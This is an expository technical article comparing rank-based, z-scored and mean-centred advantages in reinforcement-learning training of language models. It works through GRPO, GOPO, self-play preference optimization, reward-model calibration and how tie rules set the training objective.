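# Per-prompt rank normalization of reward and what it changes about what a policy learns

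## Scores, groups and ranks: what is being changed

Per-prompt rank normalization is a step in training a language model by reinforcement learning, which shifts the model towards responses that score well. The training procedure samples several responses to one prompt, scores them, and keeps only their order from best to worst. A response that scores slightly higher than the next one therefore counts the same as one that scores much higher. Most methods in use keep more information from the scores, and this difference affects both which responses the model learns to favour and which scoring errors influence what it learns.

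### How a score becomes an update

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. For each prompt in a training step, the policy samples a *group* of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can score them, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No such checker exists for summaries or conversation, so developers use a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Either way, each response $y_i$ gets a number $r_i$, its reward.

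The trainer then converts rewards into *advantages*. An advantage $A_i$ is a signed weight: a positive one makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size sets how hard the push is. The update averages the pushes:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes $y_i$ more probable. Practical versions also limit the size of each step and usually penalize drift from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

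Using $r_i$ itself as the advantage would work badly. If all the rewards happened to be positive, the update would push up every response in the group, the poor ones included. Mean-centring subtracts the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the mean reward of a group of $G$ responses from each response's reward is the same, up to a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$, as comparing each response with the average of the *other* responses in its group. A group therefore provides a learning signal only when its rewards differ. If eight answers to a mathematics problem are all wrong or all right, each gets an advantage of zero.

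Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, adds a division by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Z-scoring subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $s$. The subtraction removes the general level of the rewards. The division removes their scale, which changes how much weight different prompts get. Z-scoring keeps the shape of the distribution, so a response that stood far above the rest still does afterwards.

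### What a reward model's scores mean

Reward models come from comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the picks into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

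A reward difference of 0 means a 50% preference, a difference of 1 a 73% preference, and a difference of 3 a 95% preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training loss for a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$ as $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over all the pairs in the data.

That loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt about tax law and subtracting 4 from every score for a prompt about sonnets doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, states this as a proposition. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the stronger result that adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone changes neither the preference probabilities nor the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence. So a response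 that scores 6 on one prompt is not necessarily better, in any sense the data support, than a response that scores 2 on another.

The constant is free because people usually collect preference data by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so no comparison ties one prompt's constant to another's. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the mathematics does not require the two responses to share a prompt. Comparisons across prompts would tie the constants together.

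Mean-centring already removes the free constant, since $f(x)$ appears in both $r_i$ and $\bar r$ and cancels, so the constant is not a reason to use ranks. Any case for ranks has to rest on the sizes of the differences within a prompt, where theory and practice differ.

In theory, the sizes of score differences are meaningful. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the differences between the best possible scores equal the log-odds of preference, which are the true differences in quality (*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives a short proof). The unit is meaningful too, because doubling every difference would change a predicted 73% preference to 88% and raise the loss. This interpretation is less secure without the Bradley–Terry assumption. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever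 the fit is imperfect, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were sampled.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), the main proposal for rank-based training discussed here, argues that pairwise training mainly teaches a network which response is better, so the network's ordering of responses deserves more trust than its score differences. This seems too strong as a description of the loss, given the log-odds result, but some evidence supports it as a description of trained networks.

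Part of the trouble comes from the loss. Once a large network has learned to order nearly all its training pairs correctly, it can lower the loss further just by multiplying all its scores by a constant, because $-\log\sigma(cd)$ shrinks as $c$ grows whenever the difference $d$ is positive. The margins grow without any new information about how strongly people feel. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on HelpSteer2, a collection of human preference labels, and tested it on the benchmark RewardBench, where it put 433 pairs in the wrong order. The average margin on those mistakes was 3.8, and some margins were as large as 20. Read as log-odds, 3.8 is about 98% confidence in the wrong response, and 20 is odds of several hundred million to one.

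They also tried to recover strength of preference from trained reward models. HelpSteer2 grades each pair on seven levels, from significantly worse to significantly better. They froze three reward models trained with common variants of the Bradley–Terry loss and fitted cut-points to the score differences to predict these levels. The predictions were exactly right for 11% to 16% of 448 test pairs, while random guessing would get about 14%. A model trained on the levels from the start got 30%. So the failure comes at least partly from the usual training, not only from the labels.

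The size of a score margin also carries some information. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model whose score margins were a reliable guide to confidence, since its accuracy rose when pairs with small margins were excluded. That model was trained by ordinal regression, so the result applies only in part to models trained on Bradley–Terry pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that, among models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, the well-calibrated ones also tend to be accurate, though the link is loose.

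The order of the rewards can also be wrong. *DualEval* (2026) tested how often two reward models picked the response that a human had preferred. Accuracy ranged from 57% for a public model on coding prompts to 88% for a proprietary one on mathematics. With 195 coding pairs, 57% is barely distinguishable from chance. The argument for ranks therefore requires the sizes of the rewards to be so much less reliable than their order that discarding the sizes is a gain.

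### Two kinds of rank

Optimization researchers adopted ranks long before language models. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and breed from the better ones. When the number of offspring is proportional to a candidate's score, one unusually high-scoring candidate can take over the population early on, and later, when all candidates score about alike, selection almost stops. Darrell Whitley argued in 1989 for allotting offspring by rank, which keeps selection pressure steady. *Rank Selection*, a page in the Watchmaker software manual, explains that it then makes no difference whether the best candidate is ten times fitter than the next or 0.001% fitter. Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, also use ranks. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) explains that the search then runs identically on a function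 $f$, on $f^3$ or on any other increasing transformation of $f$, so good performance on one problem carries over to a whole class. How to weight the ranks remained open to dispute, and *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues) makes a case for favouring the low-ranked parents. Most of this work did not question the scores themselves, whereas doubt about the scores is a motive for using ranks with language models.

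For a language model, "rank among responses to the same prompt" can mean two things. The *group rank* of a response is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats, with ties counting one half:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_j < r_i] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r_j = r_i]\Big)$$

The *reference rank* is the share of the reference model's responses to the prompt that it beats:

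$$q(x,y) = P_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y') < r(x,y)\big)$$

Ties again add half their probability. Some papers call this second quantity the quantile reward, and *InfAlign* (2024) calls it the calibrated reward. A trainer can estimate it by sampling responses from the frozen reference model and computing the fraction that score lower.

If ties never occur, the reference model's own responses have reference ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever scale the reward model uses. *InfAlign* uses this uniformity to prove a result about the best policy for a given mapping from ranks to rewards and a given KL penalty strength. That policy's win rate over the reference model (the probability that its response scores higher) and its KL divergence from the reference model do not depend on which reward model or reference model is used.

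The reference rank and the group rank diverge as training succeeds. Suppose the policy has improved so much that all five responses in a group beat 95% of what the reference model would have written. Their reference ranks are then all above 0.95, but their group ranks still run from 0 to 1, and the worst response still gets a 0. The average group rank is always one half, however good the policy becomes.

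### Five responses under both rules

Choi and colleagues use group ranks. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), keeps the rest of GRPO and replaces the z-score. If $\rho(i)$ is the response's place in the group, with 1 for the highest reward and $G$ for the lowest, the advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i) - 1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The best response gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In terms of group rank, this is $A_i = 4u_i - 2$. The formula as given assumes that no two responses tie. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu et al., 2026), which builds on GOPO, gives tied responses their mean rank, which matches counting a tie as one half. Without a rule for ties, eight identical wrong answers would receive eight different advantages, from +2 down to −2, in an arbitrary order.

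GOPO's own illustration has a group of five with rewards 0.1, −1.0, 3.0, −0.1 and 0.0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation, computed with $G-1$ in the denominator, is 1.52. Sorted from best to worst, the group looks like this:

| Reward | Mean-centred | z-score | Group rank | GOPO advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 | +2.6 | +1.71 | 1 | +2 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.20 | 0.75 | +1 |
| 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.26 | 0.5 | 0 |
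| −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.25 | −1 |
| −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.92 | 0 | −2 |

Z-scoring gives the second-best response an advantage of −0.20, so the update makes it slightly less likely, whereas ranking gives it +1 and makes it more likely. Its z-scored advantage is negative because the single score of 3.0 raises the average above every other score in the group. If the top response had scored 0.2 instead, the order and the GOPO advantages would be the same, but the average would drop to −0.16 and z-scoring would give all three middle responses positive advantages.

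Which treatment is better depends on whether the 3.0 is accurate. Read as log-odds, the rewards imply that annotators would prefer the best response to the second about 95% of the time, and the second to the third about 52% of the time. GOPO puts the same step of 1 between each pair. If the reward gaps are accurate, GOPO loses useful information and trains the policy on a distinction close to a coin flip. If the 3.0 is wildly inflated, z-scoring lets one bad score determine the sign of three other advantages.

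Z-scoring limits an outlier's own advantage. Pronesti and colleagues give the maximum as $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, which is 1.79 for a group of five and exceeds GOPO's limit of 2 for groups of six or more. Raising the top reward in the example from 3.0 to 30 only increases its z-score from 1.71 to 1.79, but it affects the other four responses more. The worst moves from −0.92 to −0.50 and the three middle ones to between −0.42 and −0.44, so mediocre and bad responses receive almost the same advantage.

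The rank advantages are also larger overall, with a mean square of 2 in this group, compared with 0.8 for the z-scores. Switching from z-scores to ranks at the same learning rate therefore makes the training steps larger as well as different. This makes GOPO's training results, which favour ranks over z-scores, harder to interpret.

Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group doesn't change the advantages under mean-centring. Under z-scoring, multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change them either. Rank advantages stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order, so GOPO reduces five real numbers to one of 120 possible orderings. Mean-centring already removes the group's level, and z-scoring also removes its spread. Ranks remove the relative gaps as well, so they don't show when two scores were close. If a small error in the reward model swapped the responses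 scored 0.1 and 0.0, their z-scores would each move by 0.07, and their rank advantages would each move by 1.

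## The objective when responses are ranked against the current policy

Training on mean-centred scores has a fixed objective, the policy's expected reward, which a developer can measure at step 100 and again at step 1,000 to see whether it rose. Training on group ranks has no such fixed objective, because each response is ranked against others from the current policy, and those improve as the policy trains. Each update instead raises the probability that the policy's responses outrank those of its latest version. This often leads to the same behaviour as maximizing the score, but when outcomes are partly random, the policy can learn different behaviour or never settle on any.

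### An average that cannot rise

Fix a prompt, and write $Q_\pi(y)$ for the probability that response $y$ outscores a fresh response from policy $\pi$, with a tie counting one half. The other responses in a group are independent draws from the policy, so the group rank of $y$ equals $Q_\pi(y)$ on average, whatever the group size. The obvious objective would be the average of $Q_\pi(y)$ over the policy's own responses:

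$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[Q_\pi(y)\big]=\tfrac12$$

Two responses sampled independently from the same policy are equally likely to win, however good the policy is. The gradient of the average win rate is therefore zero everywhere, so a policy cannot be trained on it.

Ollivier and colleagues ran into this problem in information-geometric optimization (IGO), their general account of search methods that shift a probability distribution towards better candidates. IGO replaces a candidate's score with $w(q)$, where $q$ is the share of the current distribution that does better and $w$ is any non-increasing function. They call this a quantile rewriting of the objective. Its average under the current distribution is always $\int_0^1 w(q)\,dq$, whatever the scores or the distribution. They describe the result as a paradox. Right after the distribution moves, candidates that looked good no longer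 do, because a larger share of the distribution now does better than they do.

Their solution is to freeze the comparison set. While computing a step from parameters $\theta_t$, the trainer holds the opponents at $\pi_{\theta_t}$ and lets only the new policy vary:

$$W(\theta \mid \theta_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_{\pi_{\theta_t}}(y)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta W\big|_{\theta=\theta_t}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\big[Q_{\pi_{\theta_t}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

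After the step, the new policy becomes the opponent, which changes the objective. Language-model trainers do this implicitly, because they treat the ranks as constants and differentiate only the log-probabilities. GOPO's advantage is $4u_i-2$, so its expected update is four times this gradient, leaving aside step-size limits and the KL penalty. That holds even for small groups, but only because GOPO spaces its ranks evenly. If a method gives equal weight to the top fraction of candidates and none to the rest, then with small samples and small steps the effective weighting differs from the one the designer chose, as Akimoto and Ollivier (2013) note in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*.

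Designers of evolution strategies derived their update from the expected score, then replaced scores with ranks as a heuristic to improve stability, much as GOPO later replaced GRPO's z-scores with ranks. Ollivier and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, the rank-based update converges to the gradient of the frozen objective. Using ranks therefore changed what the algorithm optimized, as well as making it more stable.

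Akimoto and Ollivier explain why a series of such steps might not add up to progress. A new distribution can look better when samples are ranked against the old one, while the old one looks better when they are ranked against the new one. With evenly spaced ranks, two policies can't each beat the other, because their win rates against each other sum to one. But three policies can still form a cycle in which each beats the next.

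The known guarantee applies to cut-off weights, where the best fraction $q$ of candidates share all the weight. Under it, the score that marks off this top fraction never falls from one update to the next. The frozen objective is proportional to the chance that a new candidate lands in the old top fraction. If $q$ is 10% and that chance rises above 10%, the score that marks off the best tenth has risen or stayed the same. Ollivier and colleagues proved the result for infinitely small steps and unlimited samples. Akimoto and Ollivier extended it to any step size up to 1, where a step of 1 refits the distribution entirely to the selected candidates. With a finite sample, improvement at a given step becomes likely once the sample is large enough.

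The proof does not carry over to evenly spaced ranks, because they have no single threshold to raise. It also covers families such as Gaussian distributions, not neural networks. Akimoto and Ollivier prove a parallel theorem that when non-negative scores are used directly as weights, each such step raises the expected score or leaves it unchanged. They also warn that steady improvement does not rule out getting stuck early.

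### What one step increases

The frozen objective $W(\theta\mid\theta_t)$ is the probability that a response from the new policy beats a response from the old one. A small enough step raises it above one half.

How this compares with raising the average score depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that an update raises their mean by a small amount $\delta$. The difference between a new and an old reward is then normal with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt2$, so

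$$P(\text{new beats old})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt2}\right)\approx\frac12+0.282\,\frac{\delta}{s}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.282 is $1/(2\sqrt\pi)$. Each unit of mean reward therefore adds 0.282 divided by the standard deviation to the win rate.

Z-scoring gives nearly the same objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) found in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, in very large groups, z-scored advantages optimize the gain in mean reward divided by the standard deviation of reward under the old policy. Here that is $\delta/s$. For normal rewards, the two objectives differ by a constant factor, which on GOPO's scale of −2 to +2 is $4\times0.282=1.13$. GOPO therefore pushes the mean up about 13% harder than z-scoring does in large groups.

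Both also remove a flaw of raw scores that Bensadon (2013) points out in *Black-box optimization using geodesics in statistical manifolds*. If an algorithm follows the gradient of the expected score, multiplying the scores by 10 makes it move ten times faster.

Z-scores and rank advantages also match for individual responses, though less exactly. Their correlation is 0.98 when rewards are normally distributed. They diverge at the extremes, where rank advantages flatten out: a response two standard deviations above the mean gets a GOPO advantage of 1.91, and a response three above gets 1.99. The match is exact for groups of two, the smallest possible size. Vojnovic and Yun show that z-scoring two responses keeps only the sign of their score difference, so GRPO with pairs is already a rank method.

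The match fails when the distribution has heavy tails. If an update shifts a whole distribution with density $f$ by $\delta$, the win rate grows by $\delta\int f(r)^2\,dr$. The integral equals a coefficient divided by the standard deviation. This coefficient is 0.289 for a uniform distribution, close to the normal value, and 0.398 for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. As the tails grow heavier, rare extreme scores inflate the standard deviation without limit but barely affect the win rate, so the coefficient has no upper bound.

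Ranking also changes the direction of learning. Suppose 99% of responses are ordinary, with scores normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the other 1% score 100. Raising the share of 100s from 1% to 2% adds 1 to the mean, as much as raising every ordinary score by about 1. But it raises the new policy's win rate against the current one only from 50% to 50.5%, as much as raising every ordinary score by only 0.02. A policy trained on ranks would therefore learn mostly to improve its ordinary responses.

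Z-scoring tracks mean reward here only if groups are large. With groups of eight, 92% of groups contain no jackpot, and in those z-scoring treats ordinary differences much as ranking does. When a group does contain a jackpot, its advantage is at most $(G-1)/\sqrt G$, or 2.47 for a group of eight. At commonly used group sizes, z-scoring therefore falls somewhere between ranking and mean-centring.

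### A contest within the group

When rewards are ranks within a group, a strong response lowers the rewards of the others. This undermines a standard argument for subtracting the group's mean reward. That argument assumes that a response doesn't affect the others' rewards, in which case subtracting their average reduces noise without changing the expected update.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derived what happens in general. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total reward that the other $G-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. The gradient of the group's average reward is

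$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Mean-centred GRPO follows, up to a positive factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y)-\tfrac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

For ordinary rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$. Constants drop out because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, so the two expressions agree. For group-dependent rewards, the sign of the second term flips, so a response gets credit for lowering the rewards of the other responses in its group. The payoffs sum to zero, which is why Gao and colleagues call this a tournament.

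The ranks in a group always sum to $G/2$, because each of the $G(G-1)/2$ pairs of responses splits one point, either 1 and 0 or one half each, and each response's points are divided by $G-1$. So $\text{ext}(y)=G/2-\text{own}(y)$. In the first expression, the two terms cancel to a constant and the gradient vanishes, which is the constant-average result again. In the second, they reinforce each other, leaving $\text{own}(y)$ multiplied by $G/(G-1)$.

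If ranks are the only reward, this multiplier only makes the steps larger. It matters when a trainer adds ranks to an ordinary reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting. In groups of two, the rank part then counts for twice as much as the designer set, and in groups of eight, 1.14 times as much.

Gao and colleagues treat the flipped sign as a fault, which it is for the rewards they mainly study. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce how people in various countries answer survey questions, with a penalty on responses that matched others in the group. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the model's squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method that gives $\text{ext}(y)$ a positive sign reduced the error to 0.08.

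Applying the same correction to pure ranks would remove the learning signal entirely, because a policy can learn from ranks only through competition. Their objection to GRPO also doesn't hold here, since ranks have a constant sum and raising one means lowering others.

Gao and colleagues also explain why the rank update need not be the gradient of any objective. Suppose A and B are two responses in a finite set. If the pushes on their probabilities came from an objective, making B more common would change the push on A exactly as much as making A more common changes the push on B, because mixed second derivatives are equal. With ranks, the two changes have opposite signs. If A usually beats B, making B more common raises A's rank, while making A more common lowers B's.

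These opposite effects are harmless only if win margins add up. The margin of A over B is the probability that A beats B, minus one half. A fixed objective exists if the margin of A over C always equals the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Right-or-wrong rewards meet this condition when ties count as one half, because the margin is then half the difference in success rates. The group rank is one half plus half the difference between a response's reward and the average of the others, so ranking is the same as mean-centring apart from a constant, and its objective is the expected success rate. Three responses with fixed scores 1, 2 and 3 fail the condition, because each higher score beats each lower one by a margin of one half, while the condition would require 3 to beat 1 by a margin of one. Without a fixed objective, training can still reach the best response, but it loses the usual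 guarantee that it will.

### The same update as self-play

Researchers working on human preferences arrived at this contest from another direction, and on purpose. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted to do without a reward model because no set of scores fits cyclic preferences, which a majority can have even when each rater is consistent. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several responses, compares them in pairs and rewards each by the share of comparisons it wins. In the exact version the reward at step $t$ is

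$$r_t(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[2P(y\succ y')-1\big]$$

When the comparison just checks which response has the higher score, this equals $2Q_{\pi_t}(y)-1$, a rescaled group rank.

SPO aims for a *minimax winner*, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. One always exists, though it may have to mix several responses. The standard method trains two policies against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy playing against itself is enough, because both sides face the same problem. If the learning algorithm is no-regret, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, then the average of the policies from training approaches a minimax winner. It does so faster when one option beats every other by a clear margin.

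The SPO experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. In one experiment, three sub-populations each ranked three options consistently, but their pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the minimax winner across a range of population sizes, while training on a reward model always ended up choosing a single option.

SPO was weaker when the comparisons contained random errors. It did about as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model smooths out such errors by averaging over many comparisons, but win rates from a few samples lack this smoothing. The weakness comes from comparing responses directly rather than from ranking itself, since GOPO ranks scores from a reward model.

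*REBEL* (2024) describes the version for language models, which samples at least two completions, queries a preference model on each pair, and uses each completion's win rate as its reward. Similar schemes are now used for long-form writing, where absolute scores are hard to assign. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that compares all responses to a prompt in pairs and trains GRPO on the win rates. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares two such methods, one that uses the win rates directly and one that keeps only their order.

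When a judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one, it matters whether win rates or their ranks are used. Scores without ties always produce evenly spaced win rates, so dividing by the standard deviation only rescales them by a constant. A judge's preferences, however, may form a cycle within a group. The win rates then bunch together near one half, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

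### Fixed scores

Suppose that every response has one fixed score and that the policy can put any probability on any response. Swamy and colleagues write the self-play update as $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta Q_t(y)}$, up to the scaling of the reward, where $Q_t$ is short for $Q_{\pi_t}$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The highest-scoring response has the highest $Q_t$ at every step, so its probability grows relative to every other response's and eventually approaches 1. Training on scores leads to the same response, but at a different speed and through different intermediate policies.

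A KL penalty brings back a difference in the destination. With penalty strength $\beta$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, Vojnovic and Yun give the two solutions as

$$\pi_{\text{score}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi_{\text{rank}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{Q_{\pi_{\text{rank}}}(y)/\beta}$$

Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with $\beta=0.1$. The better one's $Q$ exceeds the other's by exactly one half, whatever the policy and whatever the score gap, so ranks give it a probability of 99.3%. Scores give it 73% if the gap is 0.1 and 99.995% if the gap is 1. The size of the gap decides how far a score-trained policy moves, and has no effect on a rank-trained one. (GRPO's usual penalty is not quite this one. Vojnovic and Yun find that in practice it acts like the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, which changes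 the formulas but not the fact that ranks ignore the gap.)

### A sure thing against a gamble

Scores can be noisy. A judge model may give the same response different marks on different runs, or an agent may depend on a website that sometimes fails. A policy may also commit to an approach but have no control over how well it turns out. Ollivier and colleagues show that IGO handles such noise without any change to the theory, by treating the randomness as an extra part of the candidate that the search distribution cannot adjust. The ranks then depend on the outcomes that occurred rather than on each option's average.

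Imagine that a policy can choose between a safe approach that always scores 1 and a gamble that scores 10 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 4. The safe approach beats it 60% of the time. If the policy plays safe with probability $p$, the expected group ranks are

$$Q(\text{safe})=\tfrac12p+0.6(1-p)=0.6-0.1p$$

$$Q(\text{gamble})=0.4p+\tfrac12(1-p)=0.5-0.1p$$

The safe approach leads by 0.1 at every $p$, so training on ranks moves the policy entirely to the safe approach. Starting from an even mix, the average score falls from 2.5 to 1, even though each new policy beats the previous one more than half the time. The final policy beats the original mix 55% of the time. Training on mean-centred scores instead moves the policy to the gamble, which raises the average to 4.

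Z-scoring can encourage or discourage the gamble. In very large groups it follows the mean and favours the gamble, and it does the same in a group of eight when the policy chooses the two options equally often. But when the policy nearly always plays safe, a gamble usually appears alone among seven scores of 1. Its z-score is then +2.47 if it succeeds and −2.47 if it fails, because the z-score of a single outlier has the same magnitude however far it lies from the other scores. With a 40% chance of success the average is −0.49, so training discourages the gamble. A policy that starts out cautious can stay cautious under z-scoring, for the same reason as under ranks.

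As with the score of 3.0 in the earlier group of five, the better answer depends on whether the 10 is accurate. When the luck is in the scoring or in an environment that a trainer can rerun, an easy remedy is to average the outcomes of each approach before ranking. Two runs of the gamble average at least 5 with probability 64%, so the gamble usually beats the sure 1 and ranking favors it. Uneven rank weights can also change how much risk the policy takes.

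### A cycle with no best choice

In the gamble, ranks at least settle on something. With three options they may not. Suppose that a policy can take one of three approaches, each of which gives one of three scores with equal probability:

| Approach | Possible scores | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---:|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Y, with probability 5/9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Z, with probability 5/9 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | X, with probability 5/9 |

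X beats Y in five of the nine equally likely pairings, because X's 2 and 4 each beat only Y's 1, and X's 9 beats all three of Y's values. The other two comparisons come out the same way, so the approaches form a cycle even though every comparison is between ordinary numbers.

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the policy's probabilities of choosing them. The expected group ranks are

$$Q(X)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{y-z}{18},\quad Q(Y)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{z-x}{18},\quad Q(Z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{x-y}{18}$$

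If the policy mostly uses X, then Z ranks highest and becomes more common. Once Z is common, Y grows, and then X returns. Under the self-play update with very small steps, the product $xyz$ stays constant, so the policy circles the even mix indefinitely. With larger steps, the product shrinks at each step and the swings get wider. Each step improves on the previous policy, but a full cycle produces no overall improvement.

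Cycling does not reduce the average score when the three averages are equal, but it does when they differ. Adding 0.1 to each of X's scores makes them 2.1, 4.1 and 9.1 and gives X the highest average, 5.1. Mean-centred training then goes to X and stays there. With rank normalization, the policy keeps circling, because every pairing has the same winner and the ranks are unchanged. The same is true for any addition below 1. If the addition exceeds 1, X also beats Z and the cycle disappears.

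It is unclear how often cycles would occur in practice. They cannot occur if the scores for every approach are normally distributed, because the approach with the higher mean then always wins more than half the time, even if the spreads differ. Cycles require score distributions that are not normal, or a judge or group of raters whose preferences are cyclic. Swamy and colleagues deliberately created a cycle with a simulated four-legged robot by setting up the preferences so that each final position lost to positions a little further round a circle. The robot kept sweeping out full circles during training, which matched the minimax winner on average, though not at any one moment.

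The self-play theorem guarantees no more than that, because it concerns the average of all the policies from training. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) has the same kind of guarantee. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that using the average would require storing and running every past version of the model, which takes too much memory and computation. Developers therefore need the last policy to converge.

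Some algorithms do achieve this. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves it for optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones to account for how the opponent is changing. GOPO makes no such correction. The paper's proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, as the even mix of X, Y and Z does.

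The KL penalty that most trainers use can also stop the circling, because the penalized contest has a single equilibrium and suitable algorithms converge to it. If the reference model picks each approach equally often, that equilibrium is an even mix of the three. With the extra 0.1 on X, the mix averages 5.03, slightly less than the 5.1 from X alone.

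## How easy and hard prompts are weighted

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves its answers to one prompt also changes its answers to others. The larger a prompt's advantages, the more influence it has on the parameters. With right-or-wrong rewards, ranking can give more weight to hard prompts, easy prompts or neither, depending on how it handles ties. With continuous scores, which rarely tie, ranking gives every prompt the same influence, even one whose responses are almost equally good.

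### How ties set the objective

Suppose that rewards are right-or-wrong and that the policy answers a certain prompt correctly with probability $p$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that a wide class of advantage rules each amount to maximizing some function $h(p)$, averaged over the prompts. A rule belongs to the class if an answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right and on how many of the others in its group are right. The slope of $h$ is

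$$h'(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[A(\text{right})-A(\text{wrong})\big]$$

averaged over what the other $G-1$ answers might be. It measures how much being right adds to an answer's advantage when the rest of the group stays the same. This slope is the prompt's weight. If the weight is 4 on a hard prompt and 2 on a medium one, a gain of one percentage point in success rate counts twice as much on the hard prompt.

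In a large group, a share $p$ of the other answers are right and a share $1-p$ are wrong. A right answer beats the wrong ones and ties with the right ones, while a wrong answer beats nothing and ties with the other wrong ones. If a tie counts as half a win, the group ranks are

$$u(\text{right})=(1-p)+\tfrac12p=1-\tfrac12p,\qquad u(\text{wrong})=\tfrac12(1-p)$$

The gap between them is one half whatever $p$ is, so the objective is $p/2$, in line with the equivalence to mean-centring noted earlier.

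Counting ties as full wins changes the ranks to 1 and $1-p$, so the gap becomes $p$ and the objective becomes $p^2/2$. Counting ties as losses gives ranks of $1-p$ and 0, a gap of $1-p$, and an objective of $p-p^2/2$, which equals $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)$.

If a trainer also z-scores the ranks, the result is the same as z-scoring the original rewards, because only two distinct ranks occur. The gap between the two z-scores is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the objective is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Davis and Recht derive this objective for GRPO, as does *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025).

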